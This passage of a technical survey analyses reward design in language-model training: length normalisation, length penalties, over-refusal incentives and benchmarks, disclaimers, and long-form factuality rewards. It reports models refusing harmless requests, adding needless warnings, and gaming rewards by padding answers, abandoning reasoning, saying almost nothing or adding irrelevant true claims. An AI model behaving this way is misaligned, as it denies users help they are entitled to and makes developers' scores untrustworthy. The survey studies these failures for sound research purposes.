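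DAPO, another 2025 method, divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. To discourage answers that run into the length limit, it also adds a penalty that starts a set margin below the limit and grows linearly to −1 at the limit. With a limit of 20,000 tokens and a margin of 4,000, an 18,000-token answer loses 0.5 and a 15,000-token answer loses nothing.

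PPO and GRPO separately clip the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead clips a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Taking that mean brings back the division by length. The table shows the downward push per token on two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1.

| Method | Divisor | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
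|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The answer's length | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant, here 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| DAPO | The group's average length, here 550 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| GSPO | The answer's length | 0.01 | 0.001 |

By this arithmetic, GSPO keeps GRPO's length bias. Liu and colleagues, working on content moderation at Meta, followed GSPO in normalising at the sequence level and found that this made training more stable and improved the final model. Steadier clipping may explain these gains better than any change in how the loss treats length.

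There seems to be no single standard for length normalisation in 2026. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the fixes for GRPO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and its advantages are the same as Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor. The guide recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate. Researchers still publish results with ordinary GRPO, so a developer should check which divisor the training code uses.

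None of these changes stops a model from dropping its reasoning when it can earn as much reward without it. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a Qwen model earned at least as much reward by guessing the label as by reasoning first. Its reasoning began to collapse towards zero length after about 70 steps, and loss variants including GSPO did not prevent the drop in performance.

### When length penalties damage reasoning models

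Many reasoning models still write very long answers when trained with a length-neutral loss, so developers add a length penalty to the reward. Applying this penalty from the start of training can destroy the reasoning.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, reproduced this with a length reward from the developers of the Kimi models. For each prompt, it computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

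and adds λ to the reward of a correct answer. A wrong answer gets λ only if λ is negative. If a group's answers run from 200 to 1,000 tokens, a wrong answer gets 0 at 200 tokens and −0.5 at 1,000. A model that cannot yet solve the problem can therefore raise its reward by giving up sooner. When Yuan and colleagues used this reward from the first step on logic puzzles, answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. Kimi's own developers had applied it only after the main training, because early use could do harm.

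Their alternative, Short-RL, applies the penalty only when three conditions are met. The answer must be correct, it must be longer than the shortest correct answer by more than a set tolerance (200 tokens for the puzzles), and the batch's accuracy must be close to the best so far. The table compares Short-RL with other penalties on the puzzles and on one of three maths set-ups.

| Length penalty | Puzzle accuracy | Final puzzle length | Maths accuracy | Final maths length |
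|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 2,632 tokens | 47.2% | 3,072 tokens |
| Kimi's, after main training | 82% | 763 | 46.8% | 1,678 |
| Reward scaled by length | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Length limit | 76% | 793 | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

On maths, Short-RL scores less than a point higher than training with no length penalty, and most of that gain comes from one extra correct answer on AIME, which has only 30 questions. It is safer to conclude that Short-RL nearly halved the length of maths answers without reducing accuracy. With the tolerance set to zero, puzzle answers became even shorter, but accuracy fell.

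In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether even a small length term on wrong answers does damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps and gave correct answers a bonus for brevity. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on a set of maths problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. After training with a length term on wrong answers weighted at only 0.01, it scored 65.8% and used 901 tokens. Weights of 0.05 and 0.10 also led to collapse.

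They attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in length when every answer in a group is wrong. I find this explanation less convincing than the collapse itself, because their printed reward formula penalises short wrong answers, while their analysis assumes a penalty on long ones. One of their two runs with no length term on wrong answers also collapsed, to 59.6%, while the other finished at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens. Restricting the penalty to correct answers probably helps, but it does not always prevent collapse. Their own method also weakens the length penalty when accuracy drops, and it cut length by 62% with accuracy close to the original model's.

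A collapse can also look like success at first. In *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts users' search queries, a fixed penalty briefly produced direct predictions that took little compute. Continued training then removed the reasoning faster than the model could keep its predictions tied to the input. The report also warns against rewarding an exact length, since a model can reach it by repeating itself. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports repetition and longer answers after applying length rewards directly. It found that length matters mainly on questions the model can solve some of the time, so a uniform penalty does the most harm on those questions.

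*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested three models and found that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls. Longer reasoning made a model's most common answer more likely to be right, but it also made individual answers vary more. The best penalty strength depended on both the model and the method, so developers have to search for it.

### When the reward model itself favours length

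Changing the length divisor in the loss works well when the reward is a correctness check and wrong answers keep getting longer. It cannot correct a reward model that scores padded answers higher, and it can make the padding worse.

In a group where three concise answers of 100 tokens score 1.0 and a padded answer of 300 tokens scores 1.2, the GRPO advantages are −0.58 for each concise answer and +1.73 for the padded one. At the point where the padded answer diverges from the others, GRPO pushes padding up by 1.73/300 and conciseness down by 0.58/100, a combined push of 0.0115. DAPO divides both advantages by the group's average length of 150, which raises the combined push by a third, to 0.0154. GRPO's division by each answer's own length therefore limits the push toward long answers with high scores, and a length-neutral loss removes that limit.

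In preference training, SimPO's average has a similar limit, because it still trains the policy to prefer whatever the raters chose. Park and colleagues' length term can offset a preference for length in the data, because it is equivalent to subtracting a flat penalty from the reward. Like any flat penalty, it can overcorrect. For the policies Bu and colleagues trained, changing the reward model was enough to shorten the answers.

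A developer can usually find out why answers are getting longer by plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately during training. If wrong answers grow while the reward stays flat, the divisor is the likely cause. If the reward rises with length among equally correct answers, the cause is the reward model. If both happen, it makes sense to correct the reward first, because switching to a length-neutral loss before then would increase padding.

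## Penalising needless refusals and caveats

Correcting for length does not discourage refusals, which are usually short. A harmlessness reward encourages them because a safety grader almost never scores a refusal as unsafe, so a real answer can at best get the same score. Developers counter this by rewarding answers to harmless requests or penalising refusals of them. The size of this reward or penalty determines how risky a prompt must look before refusing earns more total reward than answering.

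### When refusing pays

Suppose a fraction q of the prompts that look a certain way are harmful. Complying earns h on a harmless prompt and −c on a harmful one. Refusing earns s on a harmful prompt and −p on a harmless one. The expected rewards are

complying: (1 − q) × h − q × c

refusing: q × s − (1 − q) × p

and refusing earns more when

q > (h + p) / (h + p + s + c)

With h = s = 1, c = 3 and no over-refusal penalty, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. If a quarter of the people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix mean harm, the policy maximises its expected reward by refusing all of them, which turns away three harmless users for each harmful one. With p = 3, the threshold rises to 4/8, or 0.50, so answering all of them gives the higher expected reward.

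A harmlessness reward used alone doesn't reward helping (h = 0) or penalise needless refusals (p = 0). The threshold is therefore also zero, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever a prompt carries any chance of harm.

A KL penalty makes the switch gradual. In the chemicals example, without the over-refusal penalty, refusing earns 0.25 on average and complying earns 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^2.5, or about 12.

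GRPO changes this calculation because it compares answers only with others to the same prompt, and each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether a needless refusal loses one point or four. Harmful and harmless prompts then have equally strong and opposite effects on the model. The threshold is 0.50 for any values of h, p, s and c that give the right choice the higher reward on each kind of prompt, so raising p from 0 to 3 would have no effect. A developer could instead drop the division, as Dr. GRPO does, or change the mix of prompts. Doubling the number of harmless prompts that look risky lowers q from 0.50 to 0.33.

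### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two benchmarks are standard for measuring over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, including one that asks how to beat one's wife at checkers, and 200 unsafe prompts with a similar structure. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe requests, and researchers often use only its hardest part, OR-Bench-Hard.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on both benchmarks and two others. A language model classified each answer as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table shows some results on OR-Bench, which also includes a set of harmful prompts.

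| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across the models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. But the models differ in ability and training, so the correlation doesn't show that a developer could make a given model refuse less without making it less safe.

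The refusal rates are also more reliable than the harm rates. When a second language model judged the same answers, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. The XSTest over-refusal rates may be too low. Llama-3-8B's rate is reported as 4.22%, which is 19 out of 450 but not a whole number out of 250, and the other models' rates fit the same pattern. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones, the true rates are 1.8 times as high, or 7.6% for Llama-3-8B.

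### Why refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Particular words or topics seem to trigger many needless refusals. In the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

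*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of over-refusal in the training updates. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were easy to tell apart at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. The updates from harmful examples were very similar to one another, probably because refusals are repetitive, so their effects add up. These updates were closer to the update that would teach the model to refuse a lookalike than to the one that would teach it to help.

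For a small learning rate, one update on harmful examples changes the refusal's lead over the helpful answer, measured in log-probability, by about

learning rate × (overlap with refusing − overlap with helping)

where each overlap is the inner product of two gradients. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.2. Each step then adds 0.04 to the refusal's lead. If the overlaps stayed the same, 50 steps would add 2 and multiply the odds of refusing the harmless prompt by e², or about 7.4, even though every label in the training data was correct.

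Their fix, called GOAL, separates the gradients:

1. Compute the gradient for each of a set of harmful examples.
2. Find the ten directions that account for most of these gradients.
3. During training, remove those directions from the gradients of the lookalike examples, and leave the other gradients alone.
4. Add a second loss that pushes the internal representations of harmful prompts and lookalikes apart.

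The harmful examples still pull the lookalikes towards refusal. The third step only stops the lookalikes' own updates from moving along the same directions.

Chen and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of them lookalikes. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally answered 26.5% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 66.0%, and GOAL raised it to 77.0%. Most of the gain on this model therefore came from including lookalikes with helpful answers. On Gemma-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the figure from 62.3% to 58.1%, while GOAL raised it to 70.1%. Scores on a collection of four safety benchmarks changed little with GOAL, falling from 99.8% to 98.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and rising from 97.5% to 98.8% for Gemma-7B. Both models are old, and Chen and colleagues did not combine the method with reinforcement learning.

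*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) found a related spillover when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Kim and Kumar wanted the model to think through the harmful reading of a prompt before deciding how to answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded both harmful content in the model's reasoning (up to a cap of 0.3) and safety in its final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

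The safety of the final answers soon stopped improving, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The reasoning also became more harmful on ordinary requests, and the answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar explain this by a shared KL budget, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point across both kinds of prompt. Continued optimisation on harmful prompts leaves less of that budget for ordinary ones and worsens over-refusal.

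The evidence for the spillover is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. With a fixed β, the exact solution treats each prompt separately, so pressure on one prompt would not change the best answers to another. The experiment's KL coefficient was also only 0.001, as weak as DeepSeek's. The weights shared between harmful and harmless prompts may be enough to explain the effect. The pressure came from an unusual reward for harmful reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary harmlessness reward would do the same.

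To fix this, they applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the safety reward only to the answer tokens. They scored each model by the quadratic mean of two rates, how often it withstood attacks and how often it answered harmless prompts. The model trained with separated rewards scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the combined reward and 0.892 for the safety reward alone. This measure is lenient, since a model that refused everything would still score 0.707. It may also hide a fall in compliance, which would explain how the combined reward could score higher than the safety reward alone despite the damage seen during training.

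### A reward for answering sensitive but harmless prompts

The most direct fix is to reward compliance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models that can look up safety rules in a separate document of 107 entries before answering. The model decides whether it needs them. The main part of the reward is as follows:

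| Prompt | Refusal | Safe, helpful answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive but harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

An answer to a sensitive but harmless prompt earns 0.5 for being safe and 1.0 for complying. Without the compliance term, a refusal and a helpful answer would both earn 0.5, and the break-even threshold would be zero. The compliance term raises the threshold to 1.0/(1.0 + 1.5), or 0.40. As a side effect, an unsafe answer earns more than a refusal on prompts labeled harmless, so mislabeling a harmful prompt as harmless would teach the model to comply with it.

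The model first learned to imitate about 3,500 examples, then underwent reinforcement learning on roughly two harmful prompts for every five sensitive ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with the middle column averaging five over-refusal benchmarks, including OR-Bench-Hard.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe on harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
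| Original | 65.7% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 77.9% | 12.5% | 41.9% |
| Rule lookup, no training | 92.8% | 23.4% | 79.2% |
| After imitation | 96.0% | 16.3% | 47.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Reinforcement learning removed nearly two-thirds of the needless refusals that remained after imitation, and safety still improved. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. However, about 80% of the improvement in the average refusal rate came from OR-Bench-Hard, and the sensitive training prompts came from the larger OR-Bench set. On the other four benchmarks, the trained model refused 6.0% of prompts on average, compared with 8.6% after imitation and 2.6% for the original model. Qwen3-Guard scored answers during training and also judged the final tests, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that Qwen3-Guard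 rates well.

Wang and colleagues did not report a run without the compliance term, so we don't know how much it contributed to the improvement. Ordinary GRPO reduced over-refusal further, to 4.4%, than their modified version, which gives more weight to whichever of lookup and no lookup is rarer in a group, so the modification doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate experiment with the same kind of reward but no rule lookup or imitation stage, safety was more than ten points lower, so a well-designed reward was not enough by itself.

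In another experiment, a penalty of 0.1 for looking up the rules on sensitive prompts made the model stop doing so altogether in fewer than 50 steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which probably explains why such a small penalty was so effective. A small penalty on refusals or caveats could have the same effect.

### Grading what the answer contains

A compliance reward still depends on a label for each prompt, and some prompts have no correct label. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The user could be a fireworks technician or someone building a weapon. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same information.

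In 2024, OpenAI had already introduced rule-based rewards, which are more detailed than a yes-or-no reward. They split a safety policy into statements about an answer, such as "it refuses" or "it lectures the user", and a language model checks whether each one is true. The reward can then favour a brief, polite refusal over a judgmental one. The method still needs a policy that specifies which requests to refuse.

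Safe completions, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, drop that requirement for most prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score depends on how seriously the answer breaks the policy. The helpfulness score gives credit for doing the task and also for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. With invented scores, four replies to the pyrotechnics question might compare like this:

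| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General guidance without specifications | 0.7 | 0.9 | **0.63** |
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

On a harmless question, a full answer could earn 1.0 and a bare refusal only 0.1, so this reward discourages needless refusal without a separate penalty. It discourages polite redirection less. Suppose the safety grader gives a full answer a score of 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise. A bare refusal has a higher expected reward than the full answer only if q is above 0.9, but a refusal with useful alternatives does if q is above 0.5. Generous credit for indirect help can therefore teach a policy to redirect users whose questions it could have answered.

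Yuan and colleagues compared this reward with refusal training on two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers judged 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

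Helpfulness, scored automatically on a four-point scale, rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply that only explains the risks 2 points, so a model can gain a point just by adding safety advice to its refusals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that safe completions improve refusals, but weaker evidence that they reduce the number of unnecessary ones.

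### Disclaimers as a milder form of refusal

By adding a disclaimer, a model can answer and still get some of the safety reward it would get for refusing. In the legal pairs from *HARVE*, reward models mostly preferred a real answer to a disclaimer, so the pressure to add warnings probably comes from the safety score. In a hypothetical grader that multiplies helpfulness and safety, each added warning might raise safety a little and lower helpfulness by 0.03.

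| Warnings | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| One | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.693 |
| Two | 0.74 | 0.94 | **0.696** |
| Three | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.675 |

Adding a second warning to a harmless answer does almost nothing for safety, but it still raises the policy's reward. If the grader gave the answer full marks for safety without any warnings, adding even one would lower the reward. A developer can therefore test a safety grader on pairs of harmless answers that differ only in whether they include a warning. If the version with the warning gets a higher safety score, the grader is rewarding needless caution.

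Standard over-refusal benchmarks mostly miss needless caveats because they record only whether the model answered. The model that Wang and colleagues trained gave advice on winning at checkers, but first it warned that the question "could be interpreted in different ways" and said it would assume the user wanted legitimate advice. The reply counts as full compliance, and would even with five such warnings. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the judges disagreed most about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety preface, so it is hard even to classify such answers as safe or unsafe.

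Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale comes closer to measuring disclaimers, since it separates replies that only discuss the risks from those that address the request, but it does not count unnecessary warnings in an otherwise complete answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a report on the model's safety and abilities) includes what appears to be a related measure of "wet blanket" responses. The simplest direct measure is the number of warnings per answer on harmless prompts. It is most useful after a developer adds an over-refusal penalty, because a model can avoid the penalty by replacing refusals with heavily qualified answers.

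### What fewer refusals cost

A stronger penalty for needless refusals makes a model more willing to answer but no better at recognising harm. For example, 100 prompts might look equally risky to the model although 30 are harmful and 70 are not. With a refusal threshold of 0.20, the model refuses them all, including the 70 harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.50 makes it answer them all, including the 30 harmful ones.

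Now suppose the model learns to split the prompts into a group of 60, of which 3 are harmful, and a group of 40, of which 27 are harmful. The chance of harm is 5% in the first group and 67.5% in the second, so the model answers the first group and refuses the second with either threshold. It makes 13 needless refusals and gives 3 harmful answers. Learning to tell the prompts apart helps more than any change to the penalty could.

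Consistent with this, a one-sentence reminder that taught Qwen3-4B nothing new raised its safety by 12 points but doubled over-refusal. Training on both kinds of prompt improved safety and reduced over-refusal. A constraint on average harm, as in *Safe RLHF*, can help a developer choose a point on the trade-off, but improving the trade-off itself takes better recognition of harm.

Recent models from the large laboratories seem to refuse few harmless requests in ordinary use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again described over-refusal as rare. However, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled these requests better when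 the system prompt included safety instructions.

In coding tests, models that got better at refusing malicious requests have sometimes, but not always, refused more harmless ones too. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, according to Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview seems to have avoided this problem. *Section 8*, an outside summary of its system card, reports that it refused 96.72% of malicious coding requests, up from 83.31% for Opus 4.6, while its success rate on harmless and dual-use requests was 92.75%, about the same as before. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The developers ran these tests themselves, and a system card that describes over-refusal only as "rare" or "very low" can't be compared with another company's.

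Refusals can also come from outside the model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers on Fable 5 to block risky exchanges, and it set them cautiously at launch. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that some legitimate scientific and security work could be passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of tests. Another evaluator saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. By September, Anthropic had reduced the false alarms for Fable 5.1, though its classifiers still blocked some harmless uses. A developer who finds needless refusals in a finished product should first check whether a filter caused them, because retraining the model on a better reward won't change what the filter blocks.

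## Rewarding accuracy in long answers

A model that answers harmless questions instead of refusing them can still get the facts wrong. Short answers are easy to check against a reference answer, but a biography may contain thirty separate facts and have no reference. Developers therefore reward accuracy in long answers by scoring each claim. A model can raise this score by making fewer mistakes, but also by saying very little or adding true statements that nobody asked for.

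### From an answer to a score

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe a procedure that many later studies use:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts the verifiable claims, wording each so that it makes sense alone.
2. A Google search for each claim returns up to ten results.
3. A language model judges whether the results support every part of the claim.

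If the evidence supports S of the T claims, the simplest reward is S/T, which researchers call factual precision.

A claim that VeriScore counts as unsupported may still be true. Human annotators compared 320 claims with the search results and found that the results supported 55% of them, contradicted only 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore counts the inconclusive ones as unsupported too, so a true but poorly documented fact lowers the score as much as an invented one. The score therefore favours facts that are easy to find online.

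### Saying little, or adding filler

An answer that makes two safe claims, both right, has a precision of 1.0, while one that makes twenty claims and gets eighteen right has a precision of 0.9. Rewarding precision therefore favours the much less informative answer.

VeriScore's full score, F1@K, guards against this by combining precision with a form of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the typical number of claims in answers to that kind of question. With K at 20, the two-claim answer scores 0.18 and the longer one still scores 0.9.

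Another guard is to use S/(1+T), which lowers the two-claim answer's score to 0.67 and the longer one's to 0.86. But both guards count every supported claim, whether or not it helps answer the question. Under S/(1+T), an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported scores 8/11, or 0.73. Adding ten supported but off-topic claims raises its score to 18/21, or 0.86.

Adding a claim that has a probability p of being supported raises the expected score if

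(S + p) / (T + 2) > S / (T + 1)

which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1). The claim has to be a safer bet than the current score. At 0.73, a relevant detail with a 70% chance of support lowers the expected score, while an irrelevant fact with a 99% chance raises it. Plain S/T follows the same rule, so an answer that already scores 1.0 can only lose by saying more.

### Adding a judge of relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a reward with three parts:

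S/(1+T) + λ × ln(1 + S) + μ × preference

The second part rewards detail. The preference term is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers cut the time to check an answer's claims from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made the checks practical during reinforcement learning.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

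| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the judge usually preferred the original model's answers. The trained model also made more supported claims, so it was not saying less. Chen and colleagues attribute its low win rate to its facts being less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

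The preference term fixed most of this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. When the detail reward was weighted heavily, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original but again lost more than half the comparisons.

The size of the terms helps explain why. An average answer from the run with precision and preference has 29.0 supported claims and 10.8 unsupported ones. Adding twenty true but off-topic claims would raise S/(1+T) by 0.095, slightly less than the 0.1 the answer would lose if the judge rejected it. With λ at 0.1, the same additions gain 0.146, so padding raises the total reward even if the answer loses the comparison. Short answers are more vulnerable to padding. In the earlier example with 8 of 10 claims right, ten such additions gain 0.13 even without a detail reward. A fixed bonus of 0.1 may therefore be least effective against padding on subjects the model knows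 little about.

Answers did become shorter before reinforcement learning, when the researchers trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. The number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, though some of that drop may come from the new reasoning format the model learned at the same time. No humans checked the final answers, so the win rates may partly reflect GPT-4o's biases.

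### When the policy turns brief

A stricter accuracy reward gives a model more incentive to say little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if the evidence supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise. They deducted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving little information.

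If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a one-claim answer earns the point 95% of the time, a ten-claim answer 60% and a twenty-claim answer 36%. Even after the full deduction for low information, the one-claim answer averages 0.75, about twice as much as an informative twenty-claim answer.

The trained models became brief and often uninformative. On biographies, one version of Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per answer to 8.0, while the share of its claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. The share of answers with no errors rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this measure counts refusals as error-free because they contain no claims. A manual check found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions, so refusals probably account for most of the error-free answers. At that refusal rate, the model would average about 11 claims per biography it attempted,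 still well below the original 16.6.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. In one, a judge told to ignore accuracy compared each answer with the original model's and gave a point if the new one was more informative. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the new, shorter answers anyway because the original ones contained so many errors.

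The other remedy rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. It produced more detail, but accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks was lower than with either alternative. A claim count rewards a guess as much as a fact the policy can state reliably, so the policy can increase this reward by adding guesses.

### A checklist of expected facts

A reward for detail works better if it specifies which facts the answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a checklist of such facts from the model's own knowledge. They sampled eight answers to each question from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant details. During training, the model earned credit for covering the checklist, for getting the covered items right,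 and for the average truthfulness of all its claims, as scored by a small model.

The experiments with different weights used Qwen2.5-14B. The precision and recall figures are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The win rates against the starting model are for LongFact and Factory, two other sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate on LongFact | Win rate on Factory |
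|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – | – |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Both, equally weighted | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

Training on the truthfulness reward alone nearly halved recall, although a length penalty in every run may have contributed. Training on the checklist reward alone gave the highest win rates, but precision fell slightly below the starting model's. A judge's preference is therefore a useful check on relevance and completeness but poor evidence of accuracy.

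The combined reward improved both precision and recall. It still leaves some incentive for filler, because easy true claims raise the average truthfulness score. The checklist also can't reward facts that the starting model never produced. For evaluation, *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly measures recall against the facts expected for each question, which counting claims alone cannot do.

### Five methods on one benchmark

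Published gains from factuality training are hard to compare because the studies use different models, questions and graders. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five methods and then used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers scored in advance. KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO (from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*) use reinforcement learning.

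The table shows their results on 490 biographies. The last two columns credit only supported claims that are also relevant to the question.

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
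| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model on this or three other sets of questions, apart from two results in the table. FAITH's relevant precision is significantly higher, but only because its answers contain almost nothing. FactGRPO's relevant F1 is 1.7 points higher, but that gain is no longer significant if K is raised from 20 to 23. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18.

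The average length of FAITH's biographies fell from 274 words to 3, and they were often a single word. They were already this short after supervised training on short reference answers, before any reinforcement learning. FAITH's reward did not reverse this because it accepts any answer contained in the reference.

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are supported but irrelevant, and they found filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, a version trained without the preference term answered that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for precision. The first part alone would have scored 0 because it contains no verifiable claims. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

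FactGRPO's reward rose with the amount of filler, but its training may not have caused the filler. Every method that wrote long answers included filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies. Filtering for relevance removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. The 36% may be too high, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic judgments that a claim was irrelevant.

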